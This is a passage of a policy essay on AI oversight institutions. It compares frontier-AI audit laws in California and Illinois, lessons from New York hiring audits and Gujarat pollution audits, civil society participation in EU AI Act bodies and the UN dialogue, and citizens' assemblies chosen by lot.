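Illinois legislators took the opposite approach in May 2026 when they passed SB 315. The Assembly committee's analysis describes it as closely modelled on California's existing frontier AI law, plus a yearly third-party audit. The bill covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and by July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it.

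Under SB 315, auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need. They must report any material departure from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and disclose their own conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the reports, and the public gets a high-level summary. SB 315 comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than OpenAI's arrangement with its evaluators does, because an official outside the company can see the findings and enforce the law.

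The Illinois bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", few of which exist yet for frontier AI. It also requires each developer to write and follow its own safety framework, so an auditor can show that a company violated its framework but is less able to fault a framework for being too weak.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would combine the two states' approaches. A federal centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to retain one twice a year. The IVO would assess whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer complied with the law. The centre could revoke a licence or refer a case to the US attorney general. Developers would still choose their own IVO.

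New York City has required AI audits for longer, though in hiring rather than frontier safety. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor if they use certain automated tools to screen candidates. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool, but the law doesn't require them to stop using a tool that performs badly.

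Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used automated tools. The law also covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. An outsider who finds no audit usually can't tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law.

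The city's enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city department responsible for the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring algorithms to the city's helpline, and operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

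Relying on complaints was a poor way to enforce this law, because job applicants rarely know that software rejected them, especially if the employer never posted the notice. Frontier AI should be easier to oversee in one respect, since a revenue threshold identifies a handful of well-known companies that can't easily claim to be exempt. But New York's experience suggests that a public body needs to look for missing or poor audits itself, because the public often can't see enough to complain.

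### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half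 of the plants to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one.

The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plants no longer paid them.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, to check them. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

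Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than individual honesty.

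Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution levels. The heaviest polluters made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from a regulator that now received accurate reports.

This is unusually strong evidence that auditors tell clients what they want to hear when the clients choose and pay them. The effect of each reform can't be separated, because the plants received random assignment, central payment and back-checks as a package. A government that adopted only one of these reforms might see a much smaller effect.

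The pressure on auditors seems to carry over to AI. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR's case also suggests that central payment wouldn't be enough, because nonprofits in Anthropic's evaluation pilots use their own funds but still need the company to give them access to its models and staff. Random assignment would reduce this dependence only if the law also required companies to admit whichever auditor the state sent.

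Other parts of the Gujarat reform would be harder to copy. An engineer can measure a chimney's smoke a second time and compare the result with a legal limit. Auditors have no equally simple way to measure whether a model would deceive its developers, and two honest teams might reach different conclusions. Back-checks could still work for narrower tasks. A second team could rerun a sample of tests, reread some transcripts or check whether the auditor had asked for records it clearly needed.

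Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and few organisations able to evaluate their models, and some of those organisations have ties to the companies. After excluding those that are unqualified or have conflicts of interest, a state might have only two or three auditors to draw from. Gujarat's regulator also had authority over the plants and could close them. More truthful AI audits would probably have less effect if no authority could act on them.

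Government funding or a shared pool of money could break the financial link without assigning auditors at random. Anthropic proposes these options in a policy framework that the Assembly committee quotes, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. With a shared pool, developers could still choose evaluators they expect to be lenient, unless someone else made the choice.

### What California's experts recommend

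The recommendations that Newsom had ordered go some way towards the Gujarat model. The Government Operations Agency wrote them up in a report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", with advice from the state's emergency services office and outside experts, and Newsom presented them on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names four experts: Hadfield, the professors Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. Hadfield, who co-developed the idea of regulatory markets, has therefore helped advise the state on how to build one.

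Their plan would restore much of what SB 813 lost. The state, not the companies, would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Large developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn the standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise and order the immediate shutdown of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat.

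CalMatters reports that the experts also want California to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting companies hire their own. This recommendation best fits the evidence from Gujarat, but the experts make it more tentatively than the rest. They also suggest funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. So they apparently expect companies to keep paying for audits even if the state chooses the auditor. That could work if the state also set the fees and companies couldn't withhold them.

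None of this is binding without new legislation, which lawmakers could introduce from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic called the report an encouraging step on independent evaluation and other issues.

The report covers only catastrophic risk, which California law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. It doesn't cover discrimination by algorithms, lost jobs or harm to children's mental health. Its coauthors argue that once the state has credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk, it will be easier to evaluate models for other harms. That may be true of the auditors' skills and licences, but somebody still has to decide which harms to audit and how much of each to tolerate. In a regulatory market, the public is supposed to have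 its say through these decisions. SB 813's commission would have given civil society and workers two of seven votes on the standards that put them into effect. CalMatters' account of the new recommendations mentions no seats for either group.

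## The case for seats held by civil society organisations

California dropped civil society's seat from SB 813, so it was never tried. The EU and the United Nations offer more experience to draw on. Consumer associations, unions and rights groups have taken part in three European processes that write or interpret AI rules, and in July 2026 they attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Supporters of civil society seats want more of them, and want them to have more power.

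### Why organised groups?

Technical rules take years to write. The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, and a timeline from the Council of the EU projected delivery in the second half of that year. A large company can keep the same engineers on such work throughout. Members of a citizens' assembly leave when it ends, and ministers change jobs. A union or consumer association can stay involved, and its staff will remember what a company promised years earlier.

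Civil society organisations also hear from people whom AI developers rarely meet. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) published a letter to the EU AI Office that 35 organisations and researchers signed in April 2026. The signatories included the European Disability Forum, the European Network Against Racism and a federation of public service unions. If a hiring tool marked down candidates with a speech impairment, a disability federation would probably find out before a regulator did.

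Some groups also have the technical expertise to propose measures that few voters would think to ask for. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a developer used and how its models scored on safety tests.

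Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, argue that governments depend on AI companies for expertise and hope they will bring economic growth, so officials find it hard to resist when companies lobby for lighter rules. They borrow an idea from game theory that when the existing players have settled on an outcome that is bad for everyone, adding a player can move them off it. This works only if the new player can change what the others stand to gain or lose, so much depends on the powers that come with each seat. A rights group that can publish an embarrassing document or block a standard might change this, but one that can only make a short speech probably won't.

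### The EU's advisory forum

The AI Act provides for an advisory forum to help the Commission and the AI Board, a committee of member states, apply the law. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, the Commission must appoint members with recognised expertise in AI and balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The expertise requirement is reasonable for a technical body, but it favours specialist policy groups over, say, a tenants' association whose members have been refused flats by an algorithm.

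The European Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications. Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the members, along with industry associations such as DigitalEurope. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, about a fifth of the total. The Commission may still have respected the balance requirement, because academics can also represent non-commercial interests. But a trade association can register as a non-profit, so 36 may overstate the number of public-interest groups.

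Thirty-six members are too few to block an opinion on their own under a simple majority rule, or even a two-thirds rule. They would need allies among the academics or the smaller companies. They could still object publicly, which may matter more than their votes because the forum's opinions aren't binding.

The forum's main weakness is its dependence on the Commission. Article 67 allows the forum to write opinions and recommendations "at the request of the Board or the Commission", but doesn't mention opinions the forum writes on its own initiative. The article also doesn't require the Commission to explain why it rejected an opinion, or give members a right to see the files that the AI Office collects from developers. In Bovens's terms, the forum gets some information and some debate but can't impose consequences. The forum must publish a yearly report on its activities, which could at least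 let outsiders compare its advice with what the Commission did.

The forum also started late. Applications closed in September 2025, but it didn't meet until 19 June 2026. In the meantime, the Commission worked on guidelines for high-risk AI systems, and the EU negotiated the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act. EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) objects that discussions of the Omnibus took place in "Reality Checks" attended mostly by industry representatives. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had an obvious interest in the forum, but the dates support its complaint, because the forum was meant to advise on changes to the Act and didn't exist while negotiators were drafting them.

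According to the April letter, smaller groups that work with affected communities lose most from such a gap. Without the forum, groups had to contribute through informal contacts, and these smaller groups are less likely to have staff in Brussels or to know the officials already.

The forum now works more or less as the law intended. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the forum's members adopted rules of procedure on 16 November 2026 and elected two co-chairs. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and an executive of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents commercial ones. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and on recent AI incidents, and asked them to discuss AI companions or AI agents as subjects for future advice. It is too early to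 tell whether the forum's advice will change any decisions.

### The code of practice

The AI Act sets out in broad terms the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. A code of practice fills in the details, so whoever influenced the code also influenced what the law requires in practice. Arab48's account of the AI Act's enforcement (2026) describes the code as a voluntary tool companies can use to show compliance. Independent experts wrote it after consulting many kinds of stakeholder, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it.

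Nearly a thousand participants could read and comment on successive drafts of the code, but they had no vote. The experts who chaired the working groups decided what to change. The companies that would have to follow the code also attended separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to them. There, a model developer could explain its objection in person and answer follow-up questions, while a civil society group had to rely on written comments, with no assurance that a chair would read them.

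Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, concludes that large technology companies had structural advantages from early on and lobbied successfully for a much weaker code. It draws on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so they were likely to look for it. Their evidence about companies' access is stronger than their evidence that lobbying weakened the code, because companies could have asked for a weaker code and got one without causing the change.

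The treatment of discrimination illustrates the difficulty. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most advanced models had to assess. Later drafts moved it out of this compulsory list, which in the final code contains four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Rights groups protested. Lobbying may explain the change, but the chairs also had a legal reason to make it, because the AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. Meta refused to sign the code, so companies didn't get everything they wanted either.

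The companies that signed the code have regular contact with the Commission through a Signatory Taskforce, which has met four times, most recently to discuss the chapters on copyright and on safety and security. Organisations that only commented on the drafts have no comparable body devoted to the code, although the advisory forum could take up the subject if the Commission asked.

### The standards committee

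Standards may matter even more than the code, because a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, develop the AI Act's standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. Its members are national standards bodies, which do the voting.

EU law gives special status to a few European organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses. CEN and CENELEC (2026) explain that these groups can observe any technical committee and act as experts in any working group, where the drafting takes place. They can read working documents, comment at both main voting stages and submit formal opinions on draft standards, which ordinary experts can't do. This is much better access than the advisory forum provides. A consumer expert who objects to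 a sentence can propose another while the working group is still writing the standard. However, the national bodies can still vote for a text that every consumer and union representative opposes.

Few groups have been able to use this access well. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed people with experience of standards work for a paper published in March 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. It identified obstacles including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry. A small charity might have to give one employee's working week to a committee, and its supporters would never read the drafts.

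JTC 21 has since set up a task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, the consumer organisation with special status, used money from a philanthropic fund to assemble a task force of nine consumer experts, according to its *Ongoing and past projects*. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that around 200 people registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, and that ANEC, ETUC, a small-business association and several non-profits represented civil society there.

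Companies still have many more people on standards committees than civil society organisations do. Corporate Europe Observatory examined 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Companies employ most of the engineers who know how to test AI systems, so a high share isn't suspicious in itself. But AI standards also have to protect fundamental rights, a subject on which those engineers have no special authority. For instance, a standard on bias testing has to specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

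Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions but can only recommend changes. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the adoption of AI standards, and the Commission had to answer. The inquiry shows one advantage of organised groups, since a citizen who had never heard of JTC 21 couldn't have complained about it.

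Delays have since made broad participation harder. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. One measure gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the committee. This was a sensible way to finish quickly, and it rewarded the sustained involvement that supporters of civil society seats praise. But it excluded any group that had only recently found the money to join.

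### The UN Global Dialogue

Civil society groups had a weaker position at the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva, whose co-chairs write a summary of what participants said. Five civil society coalitions afterwards published a joint account, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). Much of it consists of points they wanted the summary to include, from bans on biometric mass surveillance to a right to challenge decisions made by AI systems.

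The coalitions praised the co-chairs for bringing different groups into the meeting, and asked them to keep holding online and regional consultations beforehand. They also reported that women and Indigenous Peoples, among others, were underrepresented, that human rights got much less attention in some sessions than in others, and that governments had few direct exchanges with other participants. The last complaint is the most serious for a body called a dialogue. If civil society speakers read prepared statements and officials don't respond, the groups have been heard, but there has been no debate in Bovens's sense.

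Many of the barriers were practical. The coalitions asked the UN secretariat to help participants get visas, especially those from developing countries, to confirm speakers' places, and to announce any change to a panel at least two weeks in advance. An organisation that has to fly somebody in from Nairobi may lose its chance to speak if the programme changes late, while one with an office in Geneva can adapt. It won't be clear until the second session whether the organisers took the advice. The report comes from participants who want more access, and it doesn't count speakers or refused visas, so it is better evidence of what went wrong than of how often.

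| | Who takes part | What civil society can do | What it can see | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU advisory forum | 174 appointed members, 36 of them from non-profits | Help write advice when asked | What the AI Office presents | Has met twice; rules adopted |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with nearly 1,000 participants | Comment on drafts | Successive drafts | In force; signatories have a taskforce |
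| JTC 21 | National standards bodies and experts | Help draft, comment and submit opinions, without a vote | Working documents | Finishing delayed standards |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, with other stakeholders attending | Speak and send in proposals | Notes prepared for each theme | Second session due in 2027 |

Civil society groups cannot stop a decision in any of these places. JTC 21 comes closest to sharing power with them, but it is also the most demanding to join.

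National governments have their own arrangements, which the 2026 *Global Index on Responsible AI* tries to compare (method explained in Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026). One of its 38 indicators measures whether a government has mechanisms for including civil society in AI policy. The index scores this separately from what civil society groups do on their own initiative, which is useful because a government can ignore even active campaigners. The new edition also puts more weight on whether governments carry out their policies. The EU's experience suggests this is wise, since its advisory forum existed in law for nearly two years before it first met.

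### Whom do these organisations represent?

Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro compare civil society to the Third Estate, the commoners' delegates in the French assembly of 1789, who represented at least 97% of the population but had one vote out of three. The comparison is a good argument about voting rules but a weaker one about legitimacy, because French commoners had chosen their delegates through local assemblies, while the public doesn't choose the staff of a rights group and can't dismiss them.

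This objection applies to some organisations more than others. Union members elect their leaders, and disabled people's organisations are voting members of the European Disability Forum, but many policy institutes have no members at all. Even a large membership doesn't fully answer the objection. People join a union because of pay and working conditions, so its leaders may know little about what members think of biological risk, and national elections have the same problem.

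Civil society groups also disagree about what matters most. Those that signed the April letter mainly work on discrimination, surveillance and consumer rights, while the open letter to EU leaders was about cyberattacks and loss of control. Both sets of concerns are legitimate, but the same regulator has to divide its time between them. One co-chair of the advisory forum also now has to represent all of the forum's non-commercial members.

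Funding makes the problem harder. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from private foundations, paid for ANEC's task force and commissioned ECNL to write *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (2024), on how to enforce the Act. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes Uuk's newsletter, got most of its money from a single donation by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin in 2021. None of this shows that a donor told anyone what to say, but donors can still shape the debate, because the groups whose priorities they share can hire specialists and attend meetings while other causes go unrepresented.

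Supporters have a good reply: nobody elected the companies either. OpenAI has a seat on the advisory forum, and European voters can't remove it. If lack of a mandate disqualified civil society groups, it would also disqualify industry, and the Commission could take advice only from academics and governments. A critic could answer that OpenAI openly speaks for itself, whereas a rights group claims to speak for others. That is true, and it suggests that groups should claim less. A group needs some kind of mandate to decide how much risk everyone else should bear, but not to point out a loophole in a draft standard or ask why an auditor's report is missing pages. Lack of a mandate is therefore a much stronger objection to giving groups a vote on risk thresholds than to giving them a right to see documents and receive answers.

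Four remedies might make these organisations more representative or less dependent on their donors.

**Constituency elections** would let groups choose their own delegates, so that the Commission or a governor couldn't pick the most agreeable ones. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does something like this. NGOs and communities affected by the diseases hold three of the 20 voting seats on its board, and each constituency selects its own member. In a weaker version, NGOs can nominate candidates but governments elect them, as with the committee that reviews compliance with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights.

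Affected communities are harder to define in AI. People with tuberculosis usually know they have it, but someone rejected for a job by an algorithm may never learn that an algorithm was responsible. The voters would in practice be organisations, so delegates would answer more to other activists than to the public. Somebody would have to decide which organisations could vote, or companies could win seats by setting up friendly non-profits. "Civil society" is already a loose category, since ETUC's newsletter includes an association of small businesses in it, while the AI Act treats small businesses as commercial. Elections would still be better than appointment, because delegates who ignored their constituents could lose their seats.

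**Disclosure of funding** is the easiest remedy, and the EU already requires some of it. Non-commercial groups in its Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that lobby EU institutions, must name their largest contributors. Disclosure helps readers judge a group's advice, but the group still depends on its funders. It can also miss the funders' own conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman warns that donors to AI evaluators may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and this applies equally to donors to NGOs. An oversight body could ask groups with seats to report any such stakes they know of among their main funders.

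Rotation stops the same few organisations from becoming permanent insiders. Members of the EU forum serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew once. But when a group leaves, the body loses that group's institutional memory, which was one of the main reasons for giving it a seat. Staggered terms would reduce the loss. A body could also let an organisation keep its seat but require it to send a different person after a few years, though that wouldn't help organisations that never had a seat.

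**Paid participation** most directly addresses the barriers that groups report. Membership of the EU forum is voluntary and unpaid, according to CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025). A company's representative is on salary during a meeting, while a small charity has to take the hours from other work. The April letter says civil society's funding is constrained and uncertain. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, seems to agree. When the Commission launched a general Civil Society Platform for 30 organisations in November 2026, she said that such groups too often face "financial strain, and even harassment", according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches civil society forum amid fears of shrinking democratic freedoms*.

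Public money would reduce the influence of foundations but could make groups reluctant to criticise the government that pays them. A central fund like the one that paid Gujarat's auditors might avoid this problem. A levy on large AI developers could supply the money, provided that neither the developers nor the regulator chose which groups received it. The constituencies could choose the groups themselves, although it would then matter more who belongs to each constituency.

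## The case for citizens chosen by lot

Civil society groups find it hard to show that they speak for anyone beyond their own members. Sortition, the selection of decision-makers by lottery, offers another kind of representation. Organisers of a citizens' assembly use a lottery to select a group that resembles the population, then give its members evidence and time to discuss it before asking for recommendations. The recommendations should show what the public would conclude if everyone could study the question. Recent proposals for assemblies on AI range from local discussion groups to a global body that would help slow the AI race between the United States and China.

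### How the lottery works

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, describe the usual two-stage selection process. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, then a second lottery picks the members from those who accept. Only 2–5% of people typically accept, so 10,000 letters might produce 300 volunteers for 40 seats.

A plain lottery can easily miss a small group. Suppose that everyone agreed to serve, and that 5% of the population belongs to some minority. Each draw has a 95% chance of picking somebody else, so the chance that a panel of 40 includes nobody from the minority is:

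**0.95^40 ≈ 0.13, or about 13%**

For a panel of 100, the chance of leaving out a group that makes up 5% of the population falls to 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A larger panel helps a lot, but most countries have more than one small minority. With five separate groups of 5% each, a panel of 40 would leave out at least one of them about half the time.

Real pools are also skewed because some people, such as graduates, accept invitations more often than others. Organisers correct for this with quotas. They might require a panel of 40 to include 19 to 21 women, and set similar limits for age, education and any other feature relevant to the topic. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, warns that quotas on single features don't guarantee representation for combinations of them. A panel could meet its quotas for women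 and for people under 30 but include no women under 30.

Quotas also make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection. If 240 graduates and 60 non-graduates volunteer for a panel that needs 20 of each, a graduate has about an 8% chance of a seat and a non-graduate has about a 33% chance. Nobody can remove this gap without changing the quotas, but some selection methods add avoidable inequality to it.

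An older algorithm, which Flanigan and colleagues call LEGACY, chose members one at a time, using a rule meant only to avoid breaking a quota later. It gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection, especially those with several characteristics that were common in the pool. The researchers' own algorithm, LEXIMIN, assigns a probability to each full panel that meets the quotas. It sets these probabilities so that the lowest selection chance of any volunteer is as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It then uses them to draw one panel at random.

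For one real assembly, 312 people volunteered for 35 seats, so an equal lottery would have given each an 11.2% chance of being chosen. Under the selection algorithm LEGACY, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.32% chance. Another algorithm, LEXIMIN, gave everyone at least 6.7%. In Michigan, organisers turned LEXIMIN's output into a public lottery over 1,000 possible panels. Volunteers could look up how many panels included them, then watch lottery machines draw the winning panel's three-digit number.

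LEXIMIN makes the draw among volunteers fairer, but it can't correct for differences between volunteers and the people who never replied. Someone who gives up several weekends to discuss AI may be more interested in technology, or more afraid of it, than a non-volunteer of the same age, sex and education. Organisers can reduce this difference by paying members, covering childcare and adding a quota for attitudes to AI, but they can't eliminate it, because some people will still refuse to take part.

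The quotas also depend on honest answers. In the example above, a graduate who hid her degree would roughly quadruple her chance of a seat. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) tries to address this problem. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) points out that many lotteries give individuals the same chances but combine them into panels differently, so details of the software determine who sits with whom. The paper proposes a faster equivalent of drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas. This method would be easier to explain to a government that suspected organisers of choosing a convenient panel.

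### Why ordinary people might decide well

A politician who votes on AI rules may be thinking about donors or the next election. An agency official may hope to work for an AI company, and a rights group needs to keep its funders. Members of an assembly chosen by lot have much less personally at stake. Lobbyists can't befriend them in advance, because nobody knows who they will be until the draw. Companies could still approach them afterwards, so an assembly on AI would need rules against gifts and private contact, like those that protect juries.

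Assembly members also have more reason to study the subject than most voters do. One vote almost never changes an election, so few people will spend a week reading about biological risk before voting. An assembly member is one of perhaps 100 people, can question specialists directly, and knows that the other members will hear her opinion.

Nobody can vote assembly members out, which makes it harder to justify giving them the final decision. In Bovens's terms, an assembly works better as a forum than as an actor. Its members could make a company's executives explain themselves, and they have no career to protect by going easy on the executives. But once the assembly ends, its members don't have to explain their own judgement to anyone. Publishing their reasons and any dissenting opinions would only partly make up for this.

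Some critics think the lottery attracts too much attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy should focus on lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour, not on groups that meet briefly and dissolve. If 100 Americans spent a month studying the evidence and agreed to limit some kinds of AI training, more than 300 million others wouldn't have heard that evidence, and a company that opposed the limit could wait until the assembly had dissolved and then try to overturn it. Supporters could broadcast the sessions, but they would probably also need parties, unions or campaign groups to defend the result.

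### A witness to a slowdown

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want an assembly to help slow the development of frontier AI. They and Andrew Sorota made an earlier case for lottery-chosen citizens in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Landemore and Tang's 2026 proposal starts from a problem of trust. AI companies may all want to slow down, but each fears that its rivals won't. The US and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other, which gives American companies an excuse to reject binding rules.

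Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game based on a parable by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only if he expects somebody else to leave first. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

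Some made-up numbers show how this works. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country:

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It slows down** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* + 2. Slowing down is therefore better when 4*p* > *p* + 2, or when *p* is above two-thirds. A country that puts the probability at 50% will race, even though it would prefer that both slow down. If good evidence raises its estimate to 80%, it will slow down without any threat.

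Trust is harder to achieve in a larger group. If an AI company is 90% confident in each of five rivals separately, its confidence that all five will hold back is only 0.9^5, or about 59%, which is too low under these numbers.

The argument also depends on the 3 in the bottom row. If a lead were worth 5, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance alone wouldn't help. Landemore and Tang reject this description because they think a lead could ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that agrees with them is in a stag hunt, but one that expects a lead to bring lasting military dominance may not be. Verification could still restrain the second government if its rival would quickly detect the violation and start racing again, because the lead would then be short.

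According to Landemore and Tang, reassurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Embedded evaluators could do the verification, but a rival government has little reason to trust people the labs engage. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier labs and national governments. The assembly would have a say over the pace of development. Its influence would come from its credibility, because they think coercion is the wrong way out of a stag hunt, a situation in which each side benefits from cooperating only if the others do too.

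This independence makes it hard to say who should convene the assembly. The UN is the obvious host, but it is an organisation of governments. A private foundation could invite people from around the world without asking permission, but it couldn't make the United States or China open a laboratory to inspectors.

A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly already exists to build on. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that organisers launched it in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Patel and Wilson both help to run the assembly, so they are not neutral about its promise. They expected it to start deliberating on AI in early 2026. In March 2026, however, *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central to AI governance?* (Connected by Data, 2026) described a global assembly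 on climate and food security that had only just finished its transnational sessions.

### Could an assembly reassure Washington and Beijing?

Each government would want to know whether the other was secretly training a forbidden model. Members of the public can't find a hidden training run, so they would have to rely on inspectors. If Beijing didn't trust the inspectors, it probably wouldn't feel reassured when 100 laypeople repeated their findings. If it did trust them, it would have less need for the assembly.

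Rival states have also verified an agreement without a neutral witness. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites, so each government could rely on its own people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, have proposed an international AI agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research, and it relies heavily on verification because the parties don't trust each other. Training runs are harder to count than missiles, so inspectors may find ambiguous evidence. Interpreting it takes technical skill, which a lottery doesn't select for.

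The assembly's membership would cause further arguments. A panel of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 17 Chinese members and four Americans. A panel of 40 chosen by plain lottery would have no Americans about 20% of the time. Organisers could reserve seats for each country, but if the Chinese and American governments negotiated the numbers, they would be helping to choose a body that is supposed to be independent of them. A member who accused her own government of cheating might also face punishment when she got home. Secret ballots would give her some protection, but her government might still pressure her before the vote.

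An assembly that makes mistakes could be worse than none. If it wrongly announced that China was cheating, the United States would have a reason to start racing, and the agreement could collapse. Both governments would want evidence of the assembly's accuracy before they relied on it, and a new assembly wouldn't have any.

An assembly seems better suited to setting the standard that inspectors apply. Citizens from many countries could at least say which risks they find unacceptable, instead of leaving the labs to define their own thresholds. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly set limits for emergencies in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them. It also suggests that assemblies review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. In these tasks, members would judge what is acceptable and wouldn't have to detect anything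 themselves.

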